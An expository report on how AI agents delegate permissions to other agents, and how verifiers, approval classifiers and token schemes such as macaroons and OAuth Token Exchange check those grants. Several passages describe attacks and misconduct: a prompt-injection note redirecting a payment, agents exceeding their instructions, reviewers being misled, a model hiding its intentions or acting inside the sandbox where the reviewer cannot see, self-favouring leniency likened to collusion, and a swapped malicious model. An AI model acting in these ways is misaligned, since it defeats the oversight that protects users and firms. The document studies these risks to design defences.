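The server adds x and y to the list of caveats and computes the next code, s′ = HMAC(s, y and x). A receives s′ but not s, so no later holder can remove this caveat or any of the others.

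When A derives a macaroon for B, the approval works as follows:

1. B sends x to the verifier, which already has A's proposal.
2. The verifier decrypts x, finds c and the condition, and carries out its checks.
3. If it approves, it creates the discharge, a second macaroon that has x as its identifier and HMAC(c, x) as its first code. It adds caveats of its own: only these 186 invoices, only from B's network address, only before 15:00.
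4. B sends the server both macaroons with each request.
5. The server recomputes the codes of B's macaroon, uses s to decrypt y, and uses c to check the discharge. It refuses the request if the discharge is missing or if any caveat in either macaroon fails.

Before sending the discharge, B also has to hash the discharge's final code together with the main macaroon's. Otherwise, a dishonest service that B contacted by mistake could use the discharge to satisfy the same caveat in a macaroon of its own. The hash doesn't stop B from reusing the discharge, because B still has the original and could attach it to another macaroon with the same caveat, so the verifier has to write the recipient, the invoices and the time into the discharge itself.

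Because the caveat is in A's own macaroon, it applies to A as well. The verifier could routinely give A a discharge that works only from A's address, or the macaroon could require either A's address or a discharge. Ordinary macaroons have no "or", but Birgisson and colleagues suggest adding one, in a passage quoted in the forum post *How to implement disjuction caveats?*. If the firm instead left the caveat out of A's macaroon and relied on A to add it to B's, A could skip the verifier by not adding it.

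The server does not have to contact the verifier each time B requests a file. A discharge can last only minutes or even seconds. If each one lasted five minutes, B would need twelve to cover its hour, and the verifier could stop issuing them as soon as it received bad information about B.

Macaroons have no standard, so the firm and B's operator would have to agree on a format and probably write some of the software. Madden's (2024) slides list the lack of a standard as one reason not to use macaroons with OAuth, the web's most common system for granting software access to accounts.

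### A server that issues the token itself

The firm could instead prevent A from making tokens at all. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify how a program can ask an authorization server to exchange one token for another. The server's decision is then the verifier's decision, or the server can consult a separate verifier before it replies. A's request would include:

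- a subject token, which identifies the party that B will act for, here A;
- an actor token, which identifies B;
- the resource, here the address of the invoice server;
- the scope, such as reading the Hungarian invoices.

A must also prove its identity to the server if the firm wants to stop a thief from exchanging A's stolen token for new ones. The specification lets each deployment decide whether to require this proof.

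The server replies with a new token or an error. If it grants a different scope from the one A requested, its reply must indicate this, which suits a verifier that narrows proposals. The specification has no separate reply for a decision that is waiting for a human, so A might receive an error and have to ask again later. It also defines no field for the purpose of the grant or for evidence about B, so A would have to send those another way.

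A token can contain a may_act claim, which names a party authorised to act for the token's subject. If A's token named B in this claim, the authorization server could check the claim before issuing a token for B. This covers one field of the firm's meta-permission, the list of eligible recipients. The claim cannot express "B, but only for an hour", because Jones and colleagues define it as information about the party's identity and treat an expiry time inside it as meaningless. The firm would also have to know about B when it issued A's token. For an agent that A discovers later, the server needs some other policy.

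The new token can record the delegation in an act claim, which lists B as the current actor and can list A inside B's entry as an earlier one. But earlier actors are included only for information, and the invoice server must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. For example, if the firm later learned that an attacker controlled A when it made the proposal, the invoice server could not refuse B's token on that ground. The authorization server therefore has to do any check on how the permission reached B.

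Token Exchange does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Muruaga notes that Token Exchange records a delegation chain and can limit who acts for whom, but has no mechanism that computes a smaller permission at each step. The verifier has to compare the new token's permissions with the old one's itself.

If the verifier refuses, B gets no token. A macaroon, by contrast, exists before anyone has approved it and is safe only because the server requires the discharge. But the token in the specification's main example is a bearer token, which, like a macaroon, works for anyone who holds it. To limit it to B, the firm would need a further method to tie the token to B's key.

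### What the standards require

New proposals for OAuth mostly concern how to describe a delegation. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications provide the components but no consistent way to represent an agent that acts for somebody else. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the main internet standards, and it expires in November 2026 unless someone renews it.

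The draft separates three identities that systems often confuse: the registered software that requests the token, the party that authorises the access, and the actor that uses it. McGuinness also specifies how tokens should classify actors, so that a server can distinguish an AI agent from a person, and applies existing methods for tying a token to its holder's key. Such a token would let the invoice server identify both B, as the actor, and the party B was acting for. This helps a verifier, but it is not evidence that anyone has judged B to be a suitable recipient.

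Token Exchange comes closer, because the authorization server is a third party that can refuse a request. But Jones and colleagues place no requirements on the trust model and leave the policy to each deployment, so a server that approved every request from A would still comply with the standard. Bucci argues that OAuth and several related frameworks provide a base to build on but do not specify how to govern delegated authority. Bucci asks standards bodies to require a check at the moment of action, including whether the person behind a delegation can still redirect or withdraw it. That would catch some outdated approvals, but the check need not involve an external verifier or assess B.

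A firm that wants a third party to approve its agents' grants must write that requirement into its policy. The standards can carry the third party's decision from one system to another.

### Several approvers or a human one

If the firm doesn't want a single verifier to decide, it could require approval from k of n parties, such as two of three managers. One manager then couldn't approve a bad grant alone, and a good grant wouldn't be held up because one manager was absent. In general, k parties must approve a grant for it to pass, and n − k + 1 parties can block it by withholding approval.

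Macaroons most easily handle rules that require approval from every verifier or from any one of them. To require all of them, the server adds one third-party caveat for each verifier, and each must provide a discharge. With the proposed "or", one discharge would be enough. Two out of three can be written as a formula: the first and second, or the first and third, or the second and third. Three out of five needs ten combinations, so it is simpler to let one service collect the approvals and issue a single discharge or token once it has enough. That service must check that everyone approved the same record. If one manager approved a grant for 186 invoices and another approved one for 200, each grant has only one approval.

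Counting approvals also treats the approvers as interchangeable. For B, a Hungarian speaker could assess the sample page and a security engineer could assess how the operator stores files. The firm would learn little about storage from two Hungarian speakers' approvals, so it would do better to require one approval from each kind of expert than any two out of three.

A human approver knows things that A's proposal omits, such as that one supplier is in a dispute with the firm and would exploit any leak. But the approver needs to see the actual terms, and a prompt like "Allow the translation agent to continue?" leaves out most of them. The screen should show B's operator, the number of invoices, the types of information in them and the time limit. The software should generate this summary from the record the approver is about to sign. If A writes it, a compromised A can describe one grant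 while the approver signs another.

Bucci warns that when every action needs confirmation, regardless of its consequences, people grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions. The firm could let the rules handle requests from its own agents and ask employees only about outside agents that would see personal or financial details.

### A model that fills in a form

A language model could judge more proposals than an employee could. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a model's judgement without letting the model make the final decision. The system decides whether an agent may make a particular tool call, such as a payment. It doesn't decide whether the agent may give a permission to another agent, so despite its name it is not a system of meta-permissions. Its division of work could still suit a verifier.

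In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note in which an attacker, Eve, pretends to be Alice and asks for the money. The agent prepares a payment to Eve. Before the payment can go through, a model must answer five questions about it by choosing from fixed lists.

| Question | Possible answers | Answer for the payment to Eve |
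|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | True, false | True |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | Clear |
| How risky is the action? | High, low | High |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | Direct |
| Does the request justify the details of the call? | Aligned, misaligned | Misaligned |

An ordinary program then applies the first rule that fits from an ordered list. One rule blocks any call whose details the user's request does not justify, so the program stops the payment and returns the reason to the agent. The agent can then try again and pay Bob. If no rule fits, or the model gives an invalid answer, the program blocks the call. The model answers the first two questions from Alice's request alone, so nothing Eve writes can affect those answers.

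Ma and colleagues tested this on seven groups of tasks with five kinds of prompt injection, for a total of 7,545 attack cases. They used the same model for the agent and for the five questions.

| Model | Successful attacks, without and with MetaPermit | User tasks completed under attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 26.5% and 0% | 62.4% and 50.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.9% and 0.1% | 62.8% and 53.9% |
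| Qwen3-8B | 9.0% and 1.5% | 45.6% and 31.9% |

The 0.1% for MiniMax represents six cases in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, so no attack succeeded. The smaller Qwen3-8B was less secure, which suggests that the rules still depend on a fairly capable model.

Task completion fell most on open-ended tasks. With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the share of completed GitHub tasks from 69% to 19% and of shopping tasks from 45% to 9%. Two rival defences, CaMeL and IPIGuard, completed even fewer of these tasks, and fewer overall. During open-ended tasks, an agent often has good reason to follow instructions it finds, and a strict comparison with the original request can block the agent from doing so. A verifier might have similar trouble when an agent discovers halfway through a job that it needs help nobody had mentioned.

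Ma and colleagues also compared the form with a simpler design, in which the same model received the same information and answered only "allow" or "deny". Security was similar on a smaller sample of cases. But Qwen3-235B completed 29% of tasks with the form and only 13% with the simpler design.

The form also made decisions somewhat more consistent. The researchers gave MiniMax the same 50 requests 20 times each. The direct verdict was the same all 20 times for 32% of requests, compared with 42% for MetaPermit, so most requests still got a different decision at least once. All five answers stayed the same for only 6% of requests, but different answers often led to the same decision. A firm using this method could see which answer led to a refusal, but not whether that answer was right. Ma and colleagues accept that their rules cannot check this.

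A form for grants might ask whether the task needs all, part or none of the access. It might also ask whether B's competence is supported by an independent test, only by B's own claims, or by no evidence. A rule could then refuse any grant of confidential data that relied on B's word alone. The MetaPermit experiments don't show how well a model would answer these questions. In the payment example, the model could compare the proposed recipient with Alice's own request, which Eve could not change. The firm's instructions to A can show whether the job needs Hungarian invoices, but not whether B keeps secrets.

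### What a verifier can learn about B

For that, the verifier needs evidence about B from outside the proposal. Several kinds could exist, and each has a gap.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Signed credential | A named issuer made a claim about the holder of B's key | That the issuer was right or checked carefully |
| Test certificate | The tested version did well on the test | That B still runs that version, or keeps files confidential |
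| Registry entry | B is registered and its credentials are still valid | That anyone examined B before registering it |
| Proof of running software | Which program or machine is running | That the program is safe, and often which model it uses |
| Track record | Earlier clients reported finished jobs | That the clients were genuine, could judge the work or would have noticed a leak |

With a credential, an issuer signs a claim, a holder presents it and a verifier checks the signature. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a delegator searching for agents that a reputable AI consortium has certified to translate legal documents. The signature would prevent B from inventing the credential. The verifier would still have to decide whether it trusted the consortium, and whether skill in translating contracts carried over to invoices.

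Another weakness of test certificates is that software is easy to replace. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that an operator could register a valid identity, build up a good reputation and then secretly swap the model for a malicious one, keeping the same identifier and history. Some identity schemes include a fingerprint of the model in the agent's records, but the fingerprint is only another claim if an outside issuer vouches for it and nobody checks it while the agent runs. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software in data centres, can confirm which machine or container is running, but not which model is inside it.

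Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour over time with that of the model it claims to use. This might reveal that B had switched to a cheaper model whose translations were worse, but would be unlikely to reveal that B's operator had begun to copy the files.

Secure hardware offers better evidence of confidentiality. If B ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer, it could prove that it was running a particular unmodified program before A sent it any data. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this for sensitive tasks. If somebody had inspected the program and found that it could send output only to A, the verifier would have good reason to believe that the invoices would not leak. But B's operator, a small translation business, might be unable or unwilling to run B this way and let an outsider examine its code.

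A track record seems more informative because it comes from real work. Tomašev and colleagues describe keeping it as a ledger of finished tasks that nobody can alter, or as signed receipts in which one agent certifies that another completed a given task on a given date to a given specification. They acknowledge that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. One operator could also create many false clients to praise B, or a competitor could report failures that never happened, and an unalterable ledger would preserve these false entries.

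An honest receipt can also mislead. If B returns 186 English pages, A can certify that they arrived on time and that the totals match, but not that the translations are correct. A's receipt would still join B's record, and the next client's verifier might count it as evidence of skill. A useful receipt would have to include what the client checked and how.

A verifier with more time than A could partly test B's honesty. It could send B some made-up invoices, each with an email address that appears nowhere else, and wait to see whether anyone wrote to those addresses. A message would be strong evidence of a leak, but getting none would prove little, since a thief might sell only bank details or wait for a larger batch.

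If B has a recent test certificate, a good sample page and an operator that has signed the terms, the verifier has a fair amount of evidence about B's competence but hardly any about its honesty. Without settling whether B is honest, the verifier can narrow the grant to the 186 Hungarian invoices and have the server blank out the bank details, which B does not need. A dishonest B could still learn what the firm buys and at what price. The verifier should therefore pass the narrowed proposal to an employee who knows what the firm has promised its suppliers, because that person is better placed than a program to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

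## When a check is worth its cost and how verifiers fail

Confirming identities, applying the firm's rules and weighing the evidence about B all take time and resources, and the verifier can still be wrong. It may approve a translator that sells what it reads, or turn away an honest one. Whether the firm should require a check depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm a bad grant would do.

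### The value of a grant with and without a check

The figures in this calculation are imaginary and serve only as an illustration. Suppose there is a p = 5% chance that a translator is unsuitable. A grant to a suitable translator gains the firm g = $300, and a grant to an unsuitable one loses it L. Without a check, the expected value of a grant is

(1 − p)g − pL = $285 − 0.05L.

A check costs k = $10. The verifier misses m = 10% of unsuitable translators and rejects f = 8% of suitable ones. If a rejected grant is worth nothing, the expected value with a check is

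(1 − p)(1 − f)g − pmL − k = $252.20 − 0.005L.

The check removes nine-tenths of the expected loss. It costs the firm $32.80 per proposal, which is the $10 fee plus $22.80 in value lost when the verifier rejects good grants.

| What the translator can read | Loss from a bad grant | Value without a check | Value with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 invoices | $20,000 | −$715 | $152 |
| Only the 200 Hungarian invoices | $2,000 | $185 | $242 |
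| Redacted copies of those 200 | $200 | $275 | $251 |

If the translator can read everything, the grant is worth making only with a check. With 200 invoices the grant is worth making either way, and the check adds $57. With redacted copies the check wastes $24. It starts to pay when

p(1 − m)L > k + (1 − p)fg,

which here means a loss above about $729.

The firm will rarely know p, but a rough estimate is often enough. For the first grant, where the loss would be $20,000, the check is worth its cost if more than about one translator in 530 is unsuitable. For the redacted copies, where the loss would be $200, it is worth its cost only if more than one in six is unsuitable. A firm that can't tell whether 1% or 10% of translators are unsuitable should therefore check the first grant and skip the check on the redacted copies. It needs a better estimate only for the 200 unredacted invoices, where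 the break-even point is about one in 54.

Narrowing a grant and verifying it can partly replace each other, because both reduce the same expected loss. Narrowing the grant from all the invoices to 200 adds $900 to its value without a check, but only $90 if a check is already in place. Narrowing works even if nobody knows anything about B, but it can be expensive. If an employee had to black out the bank details at $1 a file, the redacted grant would be worth $75, and the firm would do better to send the originals and pay for the check.

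The firm could add a threshold to A's meta-permission and require a check only when the possible loss exceeds a set amount. Letting A decide when to check would be riskier, since most of the models in Chu and Huang's benchmark bought tests they did not need.

### Two verifiers that make the same mistakes

Suppose the firm requires approval from a second verifier too, with the same fee and error rates, before anyone outside can read all 10,000 invoices. If the two make their mistakes independently, both miss an unsuitable translator only 1% of the time. They also approve fewer suitable ones, because either can refuse. The value of the grant becomes

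$285 × 0.92² − 0.05 × 0.1² × $20,000 − $20 ≈ $211,

compared with $152 for one verifier. If the two always make the same mistakes, the second contributes nothing but its fee, and the value falls to about $142.

Most pairs of verifiers will be somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss an unsuitable translator is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for language models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

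If the two verifiers were that similar, both would miss an unsuitable translator 6% of the time. Assuming the same correlation for wrongful rejections, the grant would be worth about $173, and the second verifier would add $20, about a third of what an independent one would add. For the narrower grant of 200 invoices, even an independent second verifier would lower the value from $242 to $220.

Adding more judges has the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges n correlated ones are worth with the formula

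n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The main panel of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, the three leading models together are worth 1.4 independent judges.

Buying the second verifier from another company may not help much. In the same study, the leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that sharing a company had a stronger effect, but also that accurate models make similar errors even when their makers and designs differ. It compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines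 AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Leading models and small open ones shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07 in the study by Hossain and colleagues. But the small models were wrong more often. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. The firm would therefore have to test a proposed pair on cases with known answers before paying for both.

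The easiest verifier to set up would be another copy of A's model, but it would probably share A's blind spots. If A found B's card convincing, a copy that read the same card might well agree. Asking A to reconsider would be worse. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions, either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had just produced them. The models were often more lenient in the original conversation. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction.

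The leniency also made the ratings less informative. Working code got a higher rating than faulty code in 99% of comparisons when the model rated it in a new conversation, but in 89% when the model rated its code in the same response. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and giving it more time to reason did not reliably help. A verifier that uses A's model should therefore start a new session and receive only the proposal, although this removes only the leniency and not the blind spots.

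Sharing evidence can be as harmful as sharing a model. Two unrelated verifiers that rely on B's forged certificate will both approve B. This is another reason to have different experts look at different evidence. Changing only the type of model may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the two often erred in the same places.

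### How often approvers are wrong

The best measurements of automatic approvers come from coding agents, which need approval for commands that could do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that replaces the user's approval. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first stage flags anything that looks risky, and a second stage reasons about each flagged action and decides whether to allow it.

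| Stages used | Blocked among 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed among 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Missed among 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true figure behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The better setting depends on the grant. The rates come from coding commands, but they show the trade-off when put into the formula for A's invoices with the same $10 fee. At a loss of $20,000, the strict first stage gives a value of $185 and the full system gives $104. At a loss of $2,000, the full system gives $257 and the strict first stage $244. The two are equal at a loss of about $4,400. A coding tool that blocked every twelfth harmless action would be exhausting to use, but a firm guarding all its invoices might accept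 that rate of false alarms.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change but had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A verifier for A has much the same problem, because an instruction to "get the invoices translated" does not specify who may read them.

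*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether automatic reviewers can tell an authorised operation from an unauthorised one that looks the same. It groups related cases into 40 scenarios. A model that reviewed the requests directly judged every case correctly in 22 of them, and the best of three alternative methods did so in 34.

Claude Code's classifier also checks handoffs to subagents, and it can refuse a task when Claude assigns it. Anthropic explains that this check has to happen at assignment because, inside the subagent, the parent agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any action in the instruction looks authorised. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reads everything it did and can attach a warning to the results. The published error rates do not separate handoffs from other actions. Both agents work for the same user, so these checks do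 not have to establish whether an unknown party is honest.

OpenAI uses a similar reviewer in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that it approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox and stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. The test cases differ from Anthropic's, so the figures are not directly comparable. Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system ever to offer guarantees.

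Human approvers can do much worse than an automatic classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the company ran an experiment to test whether users refuse dangerous ones. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

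Habit explains part of this. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they missed most of them even at the start. They worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose, and did not know the study was about approvals. People may look harder when more is at stake. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands.

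If an employee at the firm caught only 13.6% of unsuitable translators and never refused a good one, the $20,000 grant would be worth −$589, hardly better than with no check. The firm could estimate the employee's catch rate by occasionally inserting fake proposals from plainly unsuitable translators and counting how many the employee refuses.

Anthropic had an interest in these results because it was making automatic approval the default. Some outside testing was also favorable. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, attacked the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so the classifier had very few successful attacks left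 to stop. Willison (2026), a software developer, has asked for more independent confirmation.

A verifier's errors also depend on what it can see. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, shows an approver what changed, and then keeps or undoes the changes. In 102 tasks where a tool concealed something harmful, Caper let the harm through 7.8% of the time. Six existing systems, most of which judged only the text, let it through between 35.3% and 94.1% of the time. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless tool.

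The firm could use part of this idea by having the verifier try the proposed token and list the files it opens. This would reveal a grant broader than its description. The verifier could not preview what B would do with the real invoices, because nobody can undo a disclosure. Caper cuts off the outside network for the same reason.

Repeated attempts can undermine even a good verifier. If it misses 10% of unsuitable translators and decides independently each time, an agent that submits the same bad proposal five times has a 41% chance of getting it approved. The verifier should therefore keep a record of its refusals and reopen a case only when there is new evidence. Claude Code limits retries by stopping the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and handing the decision to a human if one is available.

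### Verifiers with something to gain

A verifier may also approve a bad grant on purpose. Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that coalitions between people at different levels of an organisation can considerably reduce both supervision and communication. If the firm relies on a verifier to supervise its agents' choices, B's operator could pay the verifier to keep quiet about a bad grant.

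Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish two ways a supervisor can collude. It can investigate and then agree to misreport what it finds, or it can take the money beforehand and not investigate. They find that the organisation can ignore the second kind if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. A verifier that only had to look up B's operator in a court register would gain little by skipping the search.

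Suppose, again with invented figures, that the invoices are worth $3,000 to a dishonest translator and the verifier earns $10 a check. A bribe of up to $3,000 could leave both better off. To deter this, the firm can have somebody else re-examine a random 5% of approvals. If a re-examination always exposes a corrupt approval, the verifier must stand to lose more than $60,000 ($3,000/0.05) to be better off refusing a $3,000 bribe. If it exposes only half of them, the threshold rises to $120,000. A small verification business might not have that much to lose, so the firm would have to re-examine more approvals or narrow the grants to make the invoices worth less to a thief.

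Another option is to pay the verifier more than $3,000 for proof that a translator is dishonest. The proof would have to be hard to fake, or the bonus would encourage false accusations.

The company that runs a language model could be bribed, even though the model itself cannot spend money. A model may also favour another agent without payment. Khullar and colleagues note that when a model is lenient towards its own actions, the consequences are similar to those of deliberate collusion between models. Auto-review offers limited help against deliberate collusion. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer cannot see it.

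An inspector who is paid by the party under inspection can be corrupted without a bribe. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

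The researchers then ran a two-year experiment. According to 3ie, which promotes evaluations of development programmes, it covered 473 plants, of which 233 entered a new system. The programme assigned auditors to these plants at random instead of letting the plants choose them, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent agencies repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues report that the auditors became more truthful and falsely passed far fewer plants, and that the plants reduced their pollution. Because the programme made several changes together, it is hard to tell which mattered most.

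B's test certificate could have the same defect if B's operator chose and paid the testing company. A registry of translation agents could instead collect a fee from every operator, assign a tester at random and repeat some of the tests. This would work better for testing B's Hungarian than its honesty, which is harder to test.

The firm should also avoid a verifier that earns a commission on each completed job, as an online marketplace for agents might. It should not let A choose its own verifier either, because A could keep choosing the most lenient one.

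A verifier can also have an incentive to refuse everyone, because that is its safest policy if it pays for every leak but gains nothing from a successful translation. At a loss of $2,000 per leak, each proposal it refused without checking would cost the firm $242, the value of a properly checked grant. Re-examining a sample of refusals as well as approvals would reveal this.

### Delay and outages

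If every grant needs approval, the verifier can become a bottleneck. Suppose an employee can handle an average of 20 proposals an hour. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where proposals arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average time from proposal to answer is

1/(20 − λ) hours,

where λ is the number that arrive per hour. With 10 an hour, A waits six minutes on average. With 18 it waits half an hour, and with 19 a full hour. Above 20, the backlog keeps growing. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, list oversight that becomes saturated before humans can intervene among the ways in which systems of agents can fail.

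People may also avoid a slow check. OpenAI gives this as a reason for making its automatic code reviewer raise fewer false alarms, even if it misses some errors as a result. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The firm should therefore count the grants its agents make without approval, as well as measure the time they spend waiting for approval.

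The main remedy is to ask less often. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer in Codex sees only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, so only three actions interrupted the user.

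The loss threshold in A's meta-permission would do the same for the firm. An automatic verifier could decide most of the grants above the threshold, leaving an employee to review a few each week. The lighter workload might also help the employee stay attentive, although the poor results of fresh testers suggest that a light workload is not enough.

To cover outages, the firm needs a second verifier on standby. Requiring both to approve would make outages more frequent, because if each is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, both are available only 98% of the time. Letting A use whichever one approves would reduce outages but weaken the check. If their errors are independent, at least one of the two would approve an unsuitable translator 19% of the time. The firm's own software should instead send the proposal to the standby only when the first verifier is down, and any refusal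 the first gave before going down should still count.

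## What many grants allow together, and how they are withdrawn

A verifier that judges one proposal at a time can approve two grants that are dangerous only in combination. Suppose the firm runs B on its own machines and blocks all of B's network connections except those it deliberately opens. At 14:00, A proposes letting B read the 186 Hungarian invoices. The verifier approves, partly because B can't send them anywhere. At 14:10, M, the agent that handles the firm's correspondence, proposes letting B email outside addresses so that it can ask suppliers about illegible words. The verifier approves this too, because it involves no confidential data. With both grants, B can email the invoices to anyone.

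Each approval relied on something that the other changed. Neither A nor M broke its meta-permission, and both grants pass the subset test, because A may read invoices and M may send email. But together they have allowed B to do both, a combination that neither of them has.

The verifier could catch this by keeping a list of B's current permissions and checking each proposal against the whole list, much as AgentCap's analyser checks pairs of permissions in a policy. The verifier might then allow B to email only the suppliers' addresses, though B could still send one supplier's prices to another.

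Listing each agent's permissions separately is not enough if agents can talk to one another. If B may read invoices and its sub-agent may send email, neither holds both permissions, but B can paste an invoice into a message to the sub-agent, which can then email it. The firm's lists will also omit any permission that another company gives B. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

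### Can a given agent ever get a given permission?

Before the firm lets any agent make grants, it would like to know whether a stranger could ever gain permission to read the invoices, given everyone's current permissions and the rules for passing them on. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, called this the safety question and proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system.

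Their model records permissions in a table called an access matrix. After the two grants to B, part of the firm's matrix would look like this:

| | Invoices | Mail server |
|---|---|---|
| A | read | |
| M | | send |
| B | read | send |

The matrix changes only through commands. A command tests whether certain cells contain certain permissions and, if they do, carries out a fixed list of basic operations. These can add or delete a permission, or create or destroy an agent or a resource. For example, a command might test whether M may send email and whether M supervises B and, if both are true, add "send" to B's row. A meta-permission corresponds to the tests in such a command.

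A permission leaks when a command adds it to a cell of the access matrix that did not contain it. Most leaks are intentional, since sharing is impossible without them. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested removing the agents that the owner trusts from the matrix and checking whether the remaining agents could still spread the permission. They thought a user about to give away a permission should at least be able to tell whether it could reach someone unauthorised.

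They proved that this cannot be done in general by showing that granting rules can imitate any computer program. They used a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a row of cells, each holding a symbol, a marker on the current cell and a finite number of states. A typical rule is "in state q, if the current cell holds X, replace X with Y, move left and switch to state p". No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

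A set of permissions can copy the machine as follows:

- Each cell becomes an agent, and each agent owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a permission that the agent holds over itself.
- The machine's state becomes another permission, which only the agent for the current cell holds.
- Each rule becomes a command. For the rule above, the command tests whether an agent holds q and X, deletes both, gives that agent Y, and gives p to the agent before it.
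- When the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates a new agent.

The permissions then change with each step of the machine, and the permission that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always detect a leak could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. Harrison and colleagues also point out that one fixed set of rules can imitate every Turing machine, so for some individual systems no algorithm can check every possible starting matrix for leaks.

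The proof requires an unlimited supply of new agents. If nothing can create agents or resources, an algorithm can answer the question, but the time it needs probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. The theorem also does not rule out a proof that a particular firm's rules are safe.

Harrison and colleagues found one class of systems that an algorithm can always check, in which every command performs a single basic operation. Commands can test only whether a permission is present, not whether it is absent, so deleting something never helps to cause a leak. A command that creates an agent cannot also give it permissions, so creating more than one new agent never helps either. The shortest route to a leak therefore consists of adding permissions, after creating at most one agent, and its length is at most

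g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1,

where g is the number of kinds of permission, s the number of agents and o the number of columns in the matrix. With three kinds of permission, four agents and ten columns, a program would never need to consider a route of more than 166 steps. But Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are not very realistic. Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

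### A model with a quick answer

Other researchers fixed the rules in advance and looked for a set that was easy to check. In the take-grant model, a graph represents the system, and an arrow from one point to another shows what permission the first holds over the second. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out the four rules:

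- Take: if X has "take" over Y, X can acquire any permission that Y holds.
- Grant: if X has "grant" over Y, X can give Y any permission that X holds.
- Create: X can create a new agent or resource and hold any permissions over it.
- Remove: X can give up a permission that it holds.

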